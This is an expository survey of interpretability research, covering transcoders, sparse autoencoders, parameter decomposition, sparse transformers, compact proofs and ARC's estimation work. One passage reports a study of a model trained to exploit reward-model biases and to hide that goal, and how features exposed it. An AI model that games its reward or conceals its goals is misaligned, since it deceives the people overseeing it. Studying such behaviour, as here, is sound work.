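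To keep track of which head carried which information, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. This made the steps through the blocks of neurons nonlinear, so a graph may hold only for the exact prompt it was built from. The method also explains the attention score for each position separately, although how much a head attends to one position depends on the scores of the others. Researchers still have to search by hand for whatever kept the head from attending elsewhere.

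Other groups have continued to study attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) attributes attention scores to features and measures how much of each score remains unexplained. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for examining what an attention head does across a large body of text instead of on one prompt.

### Wider use since 2025

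Anthropic released its circuit-tracing software in May 2025. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), published with the release, claims only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode then collaborated on replications and extensions. According to Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the graphs, four teams in this project built and compared eleven kinds of transcoder.

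Better transcoders have brought modest gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers while keeping the total per token at 360. Over 100 prompts, this gave a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 when the number in each layer was fixed.

Researchers have also applied the method to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it on a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images, though human experts still have to work out the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses it on models that generate images. Features chosen from the graph corrected a model's bias towards certain colours better than features chosen because they were active together. But in one of the three models, the correction still destroyed a third of the objects in the pictures.

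*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) follows up on the poetry examples and concludes that planning appears as models grow. It counts a model as planning only if the model represents a word before producing it and this representation affects whether the word appears. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) aims to automate the grouping of features, which is slow to do by hand.

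### Features in random networks

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against learned features. The researchers trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and scored the resulting features with a common automatic test. In this test, a language model writes a description of a feature and then uses it to predict where the feature will be active. Features from random transformers scored about as well as features from trained ones.

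A random network usually gives similar activations to similar inputs, so its activations still reflect which words are in the text. An autoencoder can learn a feature for the word "bank" from any network that keeps "bank" distinct from other words. Heap and colleagues found signs that the features of trained models were more abstract, but the standard scores did not show this difference.

The result weakens any claim that relies on such scores alone. Ameisen and colleagues use similar automatic scores when they report that larger transcoders have more interpretable features, so that finding may reflect the text more than the model. The objection applies much less to tests that intervene on features. A random transformer never answers "Austin", and swapping two of its features would not reliably change its answer from one correct capital to another.

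### A test on a practical task

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. Lewis Smith and colleagues tested whether autoencoders would help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They compared classifiers that used a few autoencoder features with linear probes, which are single units trained on labelled examples to read a layer's activations directly.

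The probes worked almost perfectly, even on requests unlike those in the training data. The autoencoder features did clearly worse, and training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. The probes also need far less compute. The team decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but keep them as one tool among others.

Defenders of learned features can reply that the task suited probes because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. Features should be more useful when nobody knows what to look for.

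Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to get high scores from a reward model, a program that scores responses during training, by exploiting its supposed biases. These included higher scores for recipes with chocolate and for poems with an unrequested rhyme. The model had also learned to keep this goal secret. One transcoder feature was active almost only on text about the biases, yet it was also active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic. When they removed the conversation format from the same 100 openings, the feature was active in only one. Inhibiting this and related features reduced the probability that the model would add an unrequested rhyme to a poem from about 48% to 12%.

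Someone would have had to suspect this goal before building a probe for it. But the researchers already knew the model's hidden goal, which made the feature easy to recognise among 10 million. The case shows that features can expose a concealed motive, though it is weaker evidence that they would do so in a model nobody had deliberately altered.

### Full understanding or useful tools

In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand, and say that most research so far addresses only fragments of this goal. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar ideal, in which units are interpretable everywhere and are joined by interpretable connections that hold for every input. They say their own graphs fall short because each is valid for only one prompt.

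DeepMind's team gave up that ideal as its main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed starting from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on tasks with a clear result. They recommended trying the simplest method first, using a complicated one only if it does better, and accepting partial understanding if it solves the problem. The negative results explain much of this change, because years of work on autoencoders had improved their scores without making them better than a probe at the team's chosen task.

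Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that researchers were still making progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, and that solutions based on real understanding are more likely to keep working in new situations. A programmer who makes a bug disappear without finding its cause has little reason to expect the fix to last.

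Both sides accept that current methods cannot certify a model as safe. Lindsey and colleagues, whose work is among the most ambitious, warn that their method would very probably miss important computations in a safety audit. The two sides disagree about which kind of research would improve on this. A pragmatist can cite the random transformers as a warning against judging features by how convincing they look. Gao's side can answer that a practical task only tests for problems somebody has already thought of.

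The evidence favours the pragmatists on problems that people can describe and label, since the probes worked better and used fewer resources. The case for full reverse engineering rests on problems that nobody has anticipated, and there is little evidence for either approach on those.

Each group still uses the other's methods. Nanda and two colleagues tested Anthropic's Jacobian lens on an open-weight model in 2026. Anthropic's team continues to train autoencoders, and its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 call them a valuable tool and present a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. Changing a learned feature often fails to change what the model does, and the May issue addresses this weakness. In its early results, a feature's connections to later parts of the model helped predict whether changing it would have an effect.

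## Decomposing weights and training sparse networks

Learned features describe a network's activations rather than the weights used to compute them. A transcoder can match a block's output by a different method from the block's own, so it may not show what the weights do. Some researchers therefore try to make the weights themselves easier to understand, either by splitting a trained network's weights into simpler components or by training new networks with very few connections.

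### Splitting a matrix into components

There are endless ways to write a table of weights as a sum of other tables. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three requirements for a useful split:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component uses as little computational machinery as possible.

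The matrix W of the network that stores five features as a pentagon can be split in a way that meets all three. W has five columns, one for the direction of each feature. Let Z1 be W with every column except the first set to 0, and define Z2 to Z5 in the same way. The five components add up to W. When only feature 3 is active, Z3 alone gives the same outputs as the whole matrix. Each component also has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have, so its output depends on a single direction in the input and lies along a single direction.

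This split also helps explain the network's mistakes. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the network wrongly gives a positive output for feature 2. Removing Z2 makes that output 0, so a faithful account of the network's behavior on this input needs Z2 as well as Z1 and Z3, even though feature 2 is absent.

If any one of the requirements were dropped, a useless decomposition could qualify. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, gives only two parts for W because W has two rows. These parts are faithful and simple but not minimal, since almost every input needs both. The whole network, treated as one component, is faithful and minimal but not simple. If the components didn't have to add up to the original weights, they could imitate the network by a different method.

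### The training objective

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts with random components and trains them to reduce three losses:

1. The faithfulness loss is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
2. The minimality loss depends on the input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, runs the network with only the k highest-ranked components, and measures how far the output is from the original.
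3. The simplicity loss adds up a power p of the singular values of each active component, with p between 0 and 1. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. If p is 0.5, singular values of 1 and 0 cost 1, while 0.5 and 0.5 cost 1.41, so training favours components that act along few directions.

On the pentagon network, APD found the five directions almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but the components were only about 0.89 times their true size. APD also needs a lot of memory, because each component takes up as much as the whole network. The user has to choose k in advance, and gradients often give a poor estimate of what a component contributes.

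Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the ranking with random ablation. Their method, SPD, splits each matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A small trained network predicts the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (the network can do without it) to 1 (it can't). SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, it may be fully on, fully off or anywhere in between. The whole objective is

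L = L_faithfulness + β1 L_random + β2 L_layer + β3 Σ g^p

L_random measures how much the random ablations change the network's output. L_layer does the same with ablations in only one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term penalises importance, since without it the method could treat every subcomponent as essential. The β's set the balance between the terms.

Ablating subcomponents by random amounts exposes those that cancel each other. Suppose two of them add 5 and −5 to the same score. Removing both changes nothing, so they would look unimportant in a test that only switched both off. If the random multipliers are 0.9 and 0.2, the two contributions add up to 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 instead of 0, and the loss rises. Both therefore have to be treated as important during training.

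### Toy models with known components

SPD recovered the five components of the pentagon network with the right directions and almost exactly the right sizes. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a matrix that only copies the two hidden activations, so the correct decomposition now has seven subcomponents, five for W and two for the copying step. SPD found all seven, while APD failed. A transcoder with enough features could keep dividing the copying step into finer pieces, but SPD's subcomponents have to add up to the original weights, which limits such splitting.

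Another toy network computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 hidden neurons, so each neuron contributes to many functions. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. It gave similar results on networks with the neurons spread over two or three layers.

The two methods gave different results for the matrix leading out of the neurons. APD had split it into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly always active together, so Bushnaq and colleagues regard them as one large component. They attribute APD's result to a badly chosen k. But when they set the penalty on importance too high, SPD also produced about one subcomponent per function, and its reconstruction errors rose. They had not known the correct decomposition of this matrix beforehand, so this result is weaker evidence for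 SPD than the pentagon result.

### Decomposing a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a new version, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed about 28 million of these, which make up every matrix except the ones that turn tokens into activations and back. VPD keeps the random ablations and the penalty on importance. It puts any difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents into a leftover component. It penalises the size of this component and requires the network to be able to work without it. VPD also adds two terms.

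One term is an adversarial loss. Random sampling rarely finds the most damaging combination of ablations, so VPD searches for it by adjusting the ablations of the unimportant subcomponents to change the output as much as possible. The other term penalises subcomponents that are active on many inputs, because a single rank-one matrix can combine unrelated functions. The penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens is n × log₂(n + 1). For one subcomponent that is fully important on 100 tokens, this is about 666. Two that are each fully important on 50 tokens have a combined penalty of about 567, so training favours the split.

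VPD used about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 on each token. The table shows how well the model predicted new text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column shows how far through training the original model was, as a share of its total compute, when it first reached the same loss.

| Switched on | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
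| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones ablated by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

An explanation in terms of the important subcomponents therefore omits much of what the model learned later in training. The adversarial test also has limits. After 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, the output differed from the original by 0.83 on a measure that is 0 for identical predictions, and after 160 steps it differed by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, but the subcomponents labelled unimportant clearly matter in some combinations.

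The strongest results concern attention, which transcoders leave out. Subcomponents usually span several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would split them up. The researchers also hand-edited the weights in the part of the model that predicts emotions, which they present as a proof of concept.

They announced VPD in a forum post, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, as more or less ready for models that people care about. A reader objected that VPD seems to depend on components that matter on only a few tokens, while the circuits most worth understanding are probably useful on many. One reply was that VPD had found two subcomponents, used on almost every token, that make the model attend to the previous token. The same reply conceded that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer that are always active together.

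### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models. They showed a language model four passages that activated a component and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With VPD's components, the language model succeeded 37% of the time on GPT-2 small, 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B. With components from ASPD, Cao and colleagues' own method, it succeeded 68%, 62% and 57% of the time.

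ASPD links each component to a learned feature of the activations and switches the component on only when the feature is active. It trains the active components to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, a more direct training signal than the output of the whole model. On the Qwen matrix, removing components chosen to affect one feature was 6.7 times as precise as removing random ones.

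These results are useful, but ASPD's objective has no term that makes the components add up to the original weights. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, so ASPD gives up part of what distinguished parameter decomposition from other methods. VPD's poor scores also come from the developers of a competing method. By late 2026, researchers had applied ASPD to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, but only to single matrices of models with billions of parameters.

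### Training for readable structure

Researchers can avoid having to split dense weights by training a network with clearer structure. Mixture-of-experts models, which Shazeer and colleagues scaled up in 2017, are modular because they send each input through only some of their blocks, but the weights inside each block are still dense. In 2021, Wong and colleagues trained networks whose final layer had few connections. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tried an activation function that encourages fewer neurons to be active at once, and in 2023, Friedman and colleagues trained transformers that they could translate into readable programs.

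In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and made all the weights and biases sparse. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to 0. They gradually reduced the fraction they kept during training, until only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few input and output connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many units.

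The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave each node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. They trained the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on, and held the nodes that were off at their average activation. An on-off switch has no slope that training can use, so they used the slope of a smooth curve instead.

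They compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code equally well. At the same task accuracy, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. When they ablated only a task's circuit, performance on that task fell sharply, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The factor of 16 may partly reflect how circuit size was measured. Size was counted in connections, but pruning removed only nodes. In a dense model, each remaining neuron is still connected to every remaining node it could read from, so removing individual connections might yield smaller dense circuits.

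### A complete circuit

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first block of neurons, one neuron detects quotation marks and activates positively for both single and double marks. Another distinguishes between them by activating positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to locate the quotation mark and copies the second neuron's value.

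Suppose the detector gives the opening mark an attention score of 5 and each of the nine other tokens a score of 0. The opening mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94%, of the attention. If the second neuron is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines which mark the model writes.

Unlike an attribution graph, this account covers the attention step and applies to the whole task rather than one prompt. But it is not quite a complete account of the parts, because the circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections that its two neurons and two attention channels have to the rest of the network. Only some of the nodes had a single meaning on all the training data.

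Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict the model's mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05. They therefore predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as flat, and it did. They also caused errors by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. These tests are better evidence than a circuit's fit to the original task, because the researchers used the circuit to predict behaviour they had not used to find it.

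### The cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but also makes it worse at predicting code. Making it wider improves the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most advanced models.

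Human effort is also a limit. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, then explained each by hand in about a day. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of the explanation have another 1,217.

### From sparse models to dense ones

Because the models in use are dense, Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse models to dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a "bridge" before each attention layer and each block of neurons. A bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training also aimed to keep predictions nearly the same as the dense model's when a run switched between the models partway through.

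They then changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

This shows that the bridge found directions that affect the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes those signals in the same way as the sparse one. The two models could match at every bridge and still use different steps in between.

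Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and dense transformers learn the same basic circuits. In support, they found that the two kinds of model have trouble with largely the same tokens, and that long lists lead dense models of similar ability to make the same mistake as sparse ones. The shared mistake suggests that the dense models also average over the context, although other mechanisms might fail in the same way. If the circuits are the same, researchers could study sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 to learn what to look for in larger models. They could also train a bridged sparse model only on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

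Unlike dense training, sparse training favors solutions that need few connections, so sparse and dense networks can be wired differently even if they learn the same algorithm. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in sparse transformers can be explained, but not in dense ones. A sparse model is therefore more likely to suggest an algorithm that a dense model might use than to explain the dense model's weights, and researchers would still have to test that algorithm in the dense model. Gao and colleagues also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

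Some researchers question whether sparse training is necessary. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a dense model, have one main meaning. If he is right, dense models may be easier to interpret than advocates of sparse models assume. Neel Nanda doubts that understanding part of what each neuron does will give a complete picture, because a neuron with a harmless meaning could still contribute to a harmful plan when combined with others.

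## Proofs and calculated estimates as explanations

Researchers usually judge a circuit or a feature partly by whether people can understand it. By a more theoretical standard, an explanation is good if it lets someone derive a fact about a network with much less work than running the network on every input.

Raising an input can't lower the output of a network with only positive weights and activation functions that never decrease. If such a network has 100 on-off inputs and outputs 1 when they are all off, that one run determines its output for all 2^100 input combinations. Tracing every run would establish the same fact but save no work.

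### Proving that a transformer finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this standard to 151 small transformers, each trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models have one attention head and no MLP layers. On average, they are right on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

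The researchers wanted to prove that a model's accuracy over all these inputs is at least some number b. This guarantee is broader than the one for the verified circuits described earlier, which holds only near chosen inputs. Each proof has a procedure that calculates b from the weights and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the procedure. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations.

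To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models pick the largest number. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4 relative to the others. For example, if the input is 40, 38, 20 and 5, 40 gets about 92% of the attention and 38 gets nearly all the rest.

Because the head outputs a weighted average, a mixture of smaller numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them would do alone. For example, if the model is right on inputs such as (12, 50, 12, 20) and (31, 50, 31, 20), which contain only three different numbers, it must also be right on (12, 50, 31, 20). The proof therefore needs to cover only three numbers at a time. The accuracy it guarantees is lower than the true accuracy because it assumes the worst order for the numbers and counts an input as a failure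 if any of its simpler versions fails.

Even shorter proofs deal with only two numbers at a time. They bound different parts of the calculation separately, which can make the combined bound much too low. Suppose the model's margin for the right answer is f + g, and both parts depend on the same number in the input. For one value of that number, f is 0 and g lies between 9 and 11. For another, f is 10 and g lies between −1 and 1. Adding the lowest f to the lowest g gives −1, which doesn't rule out a wrong answer. But no single value produces both minimums. If we first take the average of g for each value and add it to f, we get 10 in both cases. The remaining variation in g lowers this by at most 1, so the new bound is 9, the true minimum.

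This averaging step works well only if g depends mainly on the shared number, and the researchers knew from studying the models that it does. The step doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation. In the table, "unexplained dimensions" are the quantities someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, given what the proof assumes about its structure.

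| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Two at a time | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without averaging | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

Understanding the models shortened the proofs, but the shorter proofs also left out more of what the models do. Some approximate the table of attention scores as a rank-one matrix, so that only the size of the attended number matters. Among such proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be better for models whose scores were closer to rank one. The bound can therefore help measure how faithful an explanation is, without relying on how convincing it sounds.

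### When small errors add up

The rank-one description is very accurate for the finished table of scores, whose largest singular value is about 600 times the next. Calculating that table means multiplying several matrices, so the researchers tried to save work by simplifying each matrix separately. This introduced only small errors, but to prove a limit on the total error, the researchers had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

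In a calculation, 10,000 errors of size 0.001 add up to 10 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 0.1 if their signs are independent and random. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows why the errors in this particular network cancel, and there may be no short way to show that. Gross and colleagues expect this problem to hinder proofs about deeper networks, where errors can compound from layer to layer. They studied single-layer models, and say the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insight into how those models work.

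### Estimates that presume independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, proposes giving up the guarantee. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) asks for a general method of producing best estimates, which researchers could revise as they learn more. The method would treat quantities as independent unless there is an argument that they are related. For the 10,000 errors above, it would estimate a total of about 0.1. If someone then showed that half of the errors always share a sign, the estimate would rise to about 5.

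A one-unit network illustrates the kind of approximation involved. Its input x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and its output is ReLU(x) − 1. We estimate the probability that the output is positive by pretending that the output is Gaussian too.

1. ReLU(x) has a mean of 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and its average square is 0.5. Its variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.
2. Subtracting 1 gives the output a mean of −0.601 and leaves the standard deviation at √0.341 = 0.584.
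3. Zero is 0.601/0.584 = 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian variable exceeds this with a probability of about 0.152.

The true probability is 0.159, because the output is positive exactly when x is above 1. The estimate is close even though the output's distribution is far from Gaussian, with the output exactly −1 half the time. The approximation is much worse for rare events. If the output is ReLU(x) − 3, the same steps give a probability of about 4 in a million, but the true probability is about 1,350 in a million.

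In a deeper network, each layer's approximation is the starting point for the next, so errors can accumulate. Ignoring the dependence between units can also cause errors. Suppose two units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the next layer adds them. If they were independent, the sum would have a variance of 0.68. The true variance is 0.36, because one unit is always off when the other is on. Including the covariance of the two units corrects the estimate.

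An estimate can be wrong if it only accounts for how variables are related in pairs. Suppose two inputs, x1 and x2, are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Then any two of x1, x2 and their exclusive-or are also independent. Someone who checked only pairs would estimate that all three are 1 in one case out of eight. This never happens, because the exclusive-or is 0 when both inputs are 1.

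Statisticians describe such relations with cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders describe relations among three or more variables not captured by the lower orders. For a Gaussian distribution, all the higher ones are zero. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, starts with the cumulants of the input and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. The effect of multiplying by a weight matrix is easy to calculate exactly, but the effect of an activation function has to be approximated. Keeping every cumulant soon becomes impractical, because a layer of 256 units has about 65,000 entries for pairs, 17 million for triples and 4.3 billion for groups of four.

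### Comparing estimates with random sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested whether cumulant propagation does better. Their networks had random weights, but their method estimates the average output of one network with known weights, whereas some theories average over weights.

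Sampling N random inputs gives an average squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. For a network of fixed depth and width n, tracking cumulants up to order K gives an error that shrinks like 1/n^K. Wu and colleagues proved that, for polynomial activation functions and high enough accuracy, their best method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling.

Their experiments used ReLU networks. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised the software.

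The advantage was greatest for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 to within 30%. Sampling would almost always have found no examples and given an estimate of 0. ARC cares about such estimates because a dangerous action might be too rare to appear in any test.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and it offers prizes for better ones. A later phase of the contest used networks with 32 layers. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's forum digest of the published entries, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at a depth of 4 to 1.3-fold at 32. Sampling-based methods did best among these entries. The digest is unreviewed, its author prepared it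 with a language model's help, and the highest-scoring contestants had not published their methods, but it is consistent with ARC's own account.

### From random weights to trained ones

Random weights rarely produce strong relations among particular groups of units, so ignoring most high-order cumulants is usually safe in random networks. But training can create such relations, as the exclusive-or example shows. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* therefore suggests giving the method "advice" about which relations to track and updating this advice at every training step. The group has not yet shown that this works.

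ARC set out its goal in *Competing with sampling* (2025). It conjectures that, for any type of network, some method can match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation if given a suitable explanation of the network. The method must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has 2^20 possible inputs and outputs 1 on all 100 that are tested, but the explanation gives no reason to expect an output other than 0. The method should then estimate the average output as 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, whereas sampling would give 1. An explanation that showed why the network always outputs 1 would raise the method's estimate to 1.

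Such an explanation could be as long as the network itself and just as hard for a person to read. It also can't simply contain the answer, because ARC requires it to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but not a complete solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer and trained output weights.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how hard even tiny trained networks can be to explain. It presents a set of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters as a challenge to researchers who hope to understand networks completely. Some are recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and have to give the position of the second largest.

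The version for two numbers has 10 parameters, and ARC used its analysis to build a perfect version by hand. After reading the first number, a, the two hidden units hold ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a), whose difference is a. After the second number, b, they hold ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b). The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, which is b − a, and the score for the second position is a − b. The first position therefore scores higher exactly when a is smaller.

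The trained network works in a similar way but doesn't weigh the two numbers quite equally. In the regions where this matters, its weights for a and b differ by about 1 part in 2,048. For Gaussian inputs, this tilts the boundary between the two answers, causing an error about once in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 13,000, cases. This estimate is very close to the measured rate, and getting it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

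| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | much more efficient than sampling |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | no adequate estimate |

In the largest of these three networks, ARC found units that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one position left out. The researchers used this idea to build a network that scores 99%. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in their own design, and small approximation errors grew as they added more units to the explanation. They had a plausible account of some parts, but not an explanation that predicts how well the whole network performs.

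ARC also has a stricter test for complete understanding, called surprise accounting. Each check in an explanation adds surprise, measured in bits, and results that were less likely beforehand add more. A result with a probability of one half adds 1 bit. The explanation of the 10-parameter network totals about 40 bits, including 22 for finding that two pairs of weights nearly match. An explanation is complete if its total, plus any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy, is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. Listing every case in a deep network would fail this test because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth.

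### Does every striking behaviour have a reason?

The Alignment Research Center's programme depends on the idea that if a network does something very unlikely by chance, there is a structural reason that an estimate can use. *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes this idea from mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For instance, prime numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are in a certain sense more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, although their only proof relies on strong forms of the unproven Riemann hypothesis.

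To make the idea precise, ARC considers reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Suppose a circuit has 30 bits, and no input that ends in ten zeros gives an output that ends in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, about 1,024 of the 2^20 inputs that end in ten zeros would give outputs that do too, and the probability that none would is less than 1 in 10^444.

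The conjecture is that every circuit with this property has a short piece of advice that a fast checking program would accept, while almost no random circuit has any such advice. The program may accept some circuits that lack the property, so the advice is weaker than a proof. If it accepted only circuits with the property, every such circuit would have a short, quickly checkable proof, and NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

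Ordinary luck doesn't count as a coincidence here. Hilton, who leads research at ARC, points out that 10 bits can distinguish about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten of them will be true for no particular reason.

There is little evidence for the conjecture. Neyman, also of ARC, reports that in experiments where small circuits were generated in one particular way, those with the property had very obvious structure. Structure could be much harder to find in large circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose wide random networks as another test case. They prove that such networks give nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. ReLU doesn't meet this condition, but ReLU shifted down by 0.399 does.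 If a network of this kind had a strikingly regular output, it would be a good place to look for a reason for that regularity.

According to *refuting NCP*, a sceptical personal essay, the principle probably holds for many compressible systems but not in general. Cryptography gives a more specific reason to doubt that we can find explanations. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, the reason for its behaviour might exist but be impossible to find in practice.

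The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid this problem by recording structure as training creates it, using about as much compute as training itself. It doesn't yet know how to describe such structure or use it in an estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a "huge red flag".
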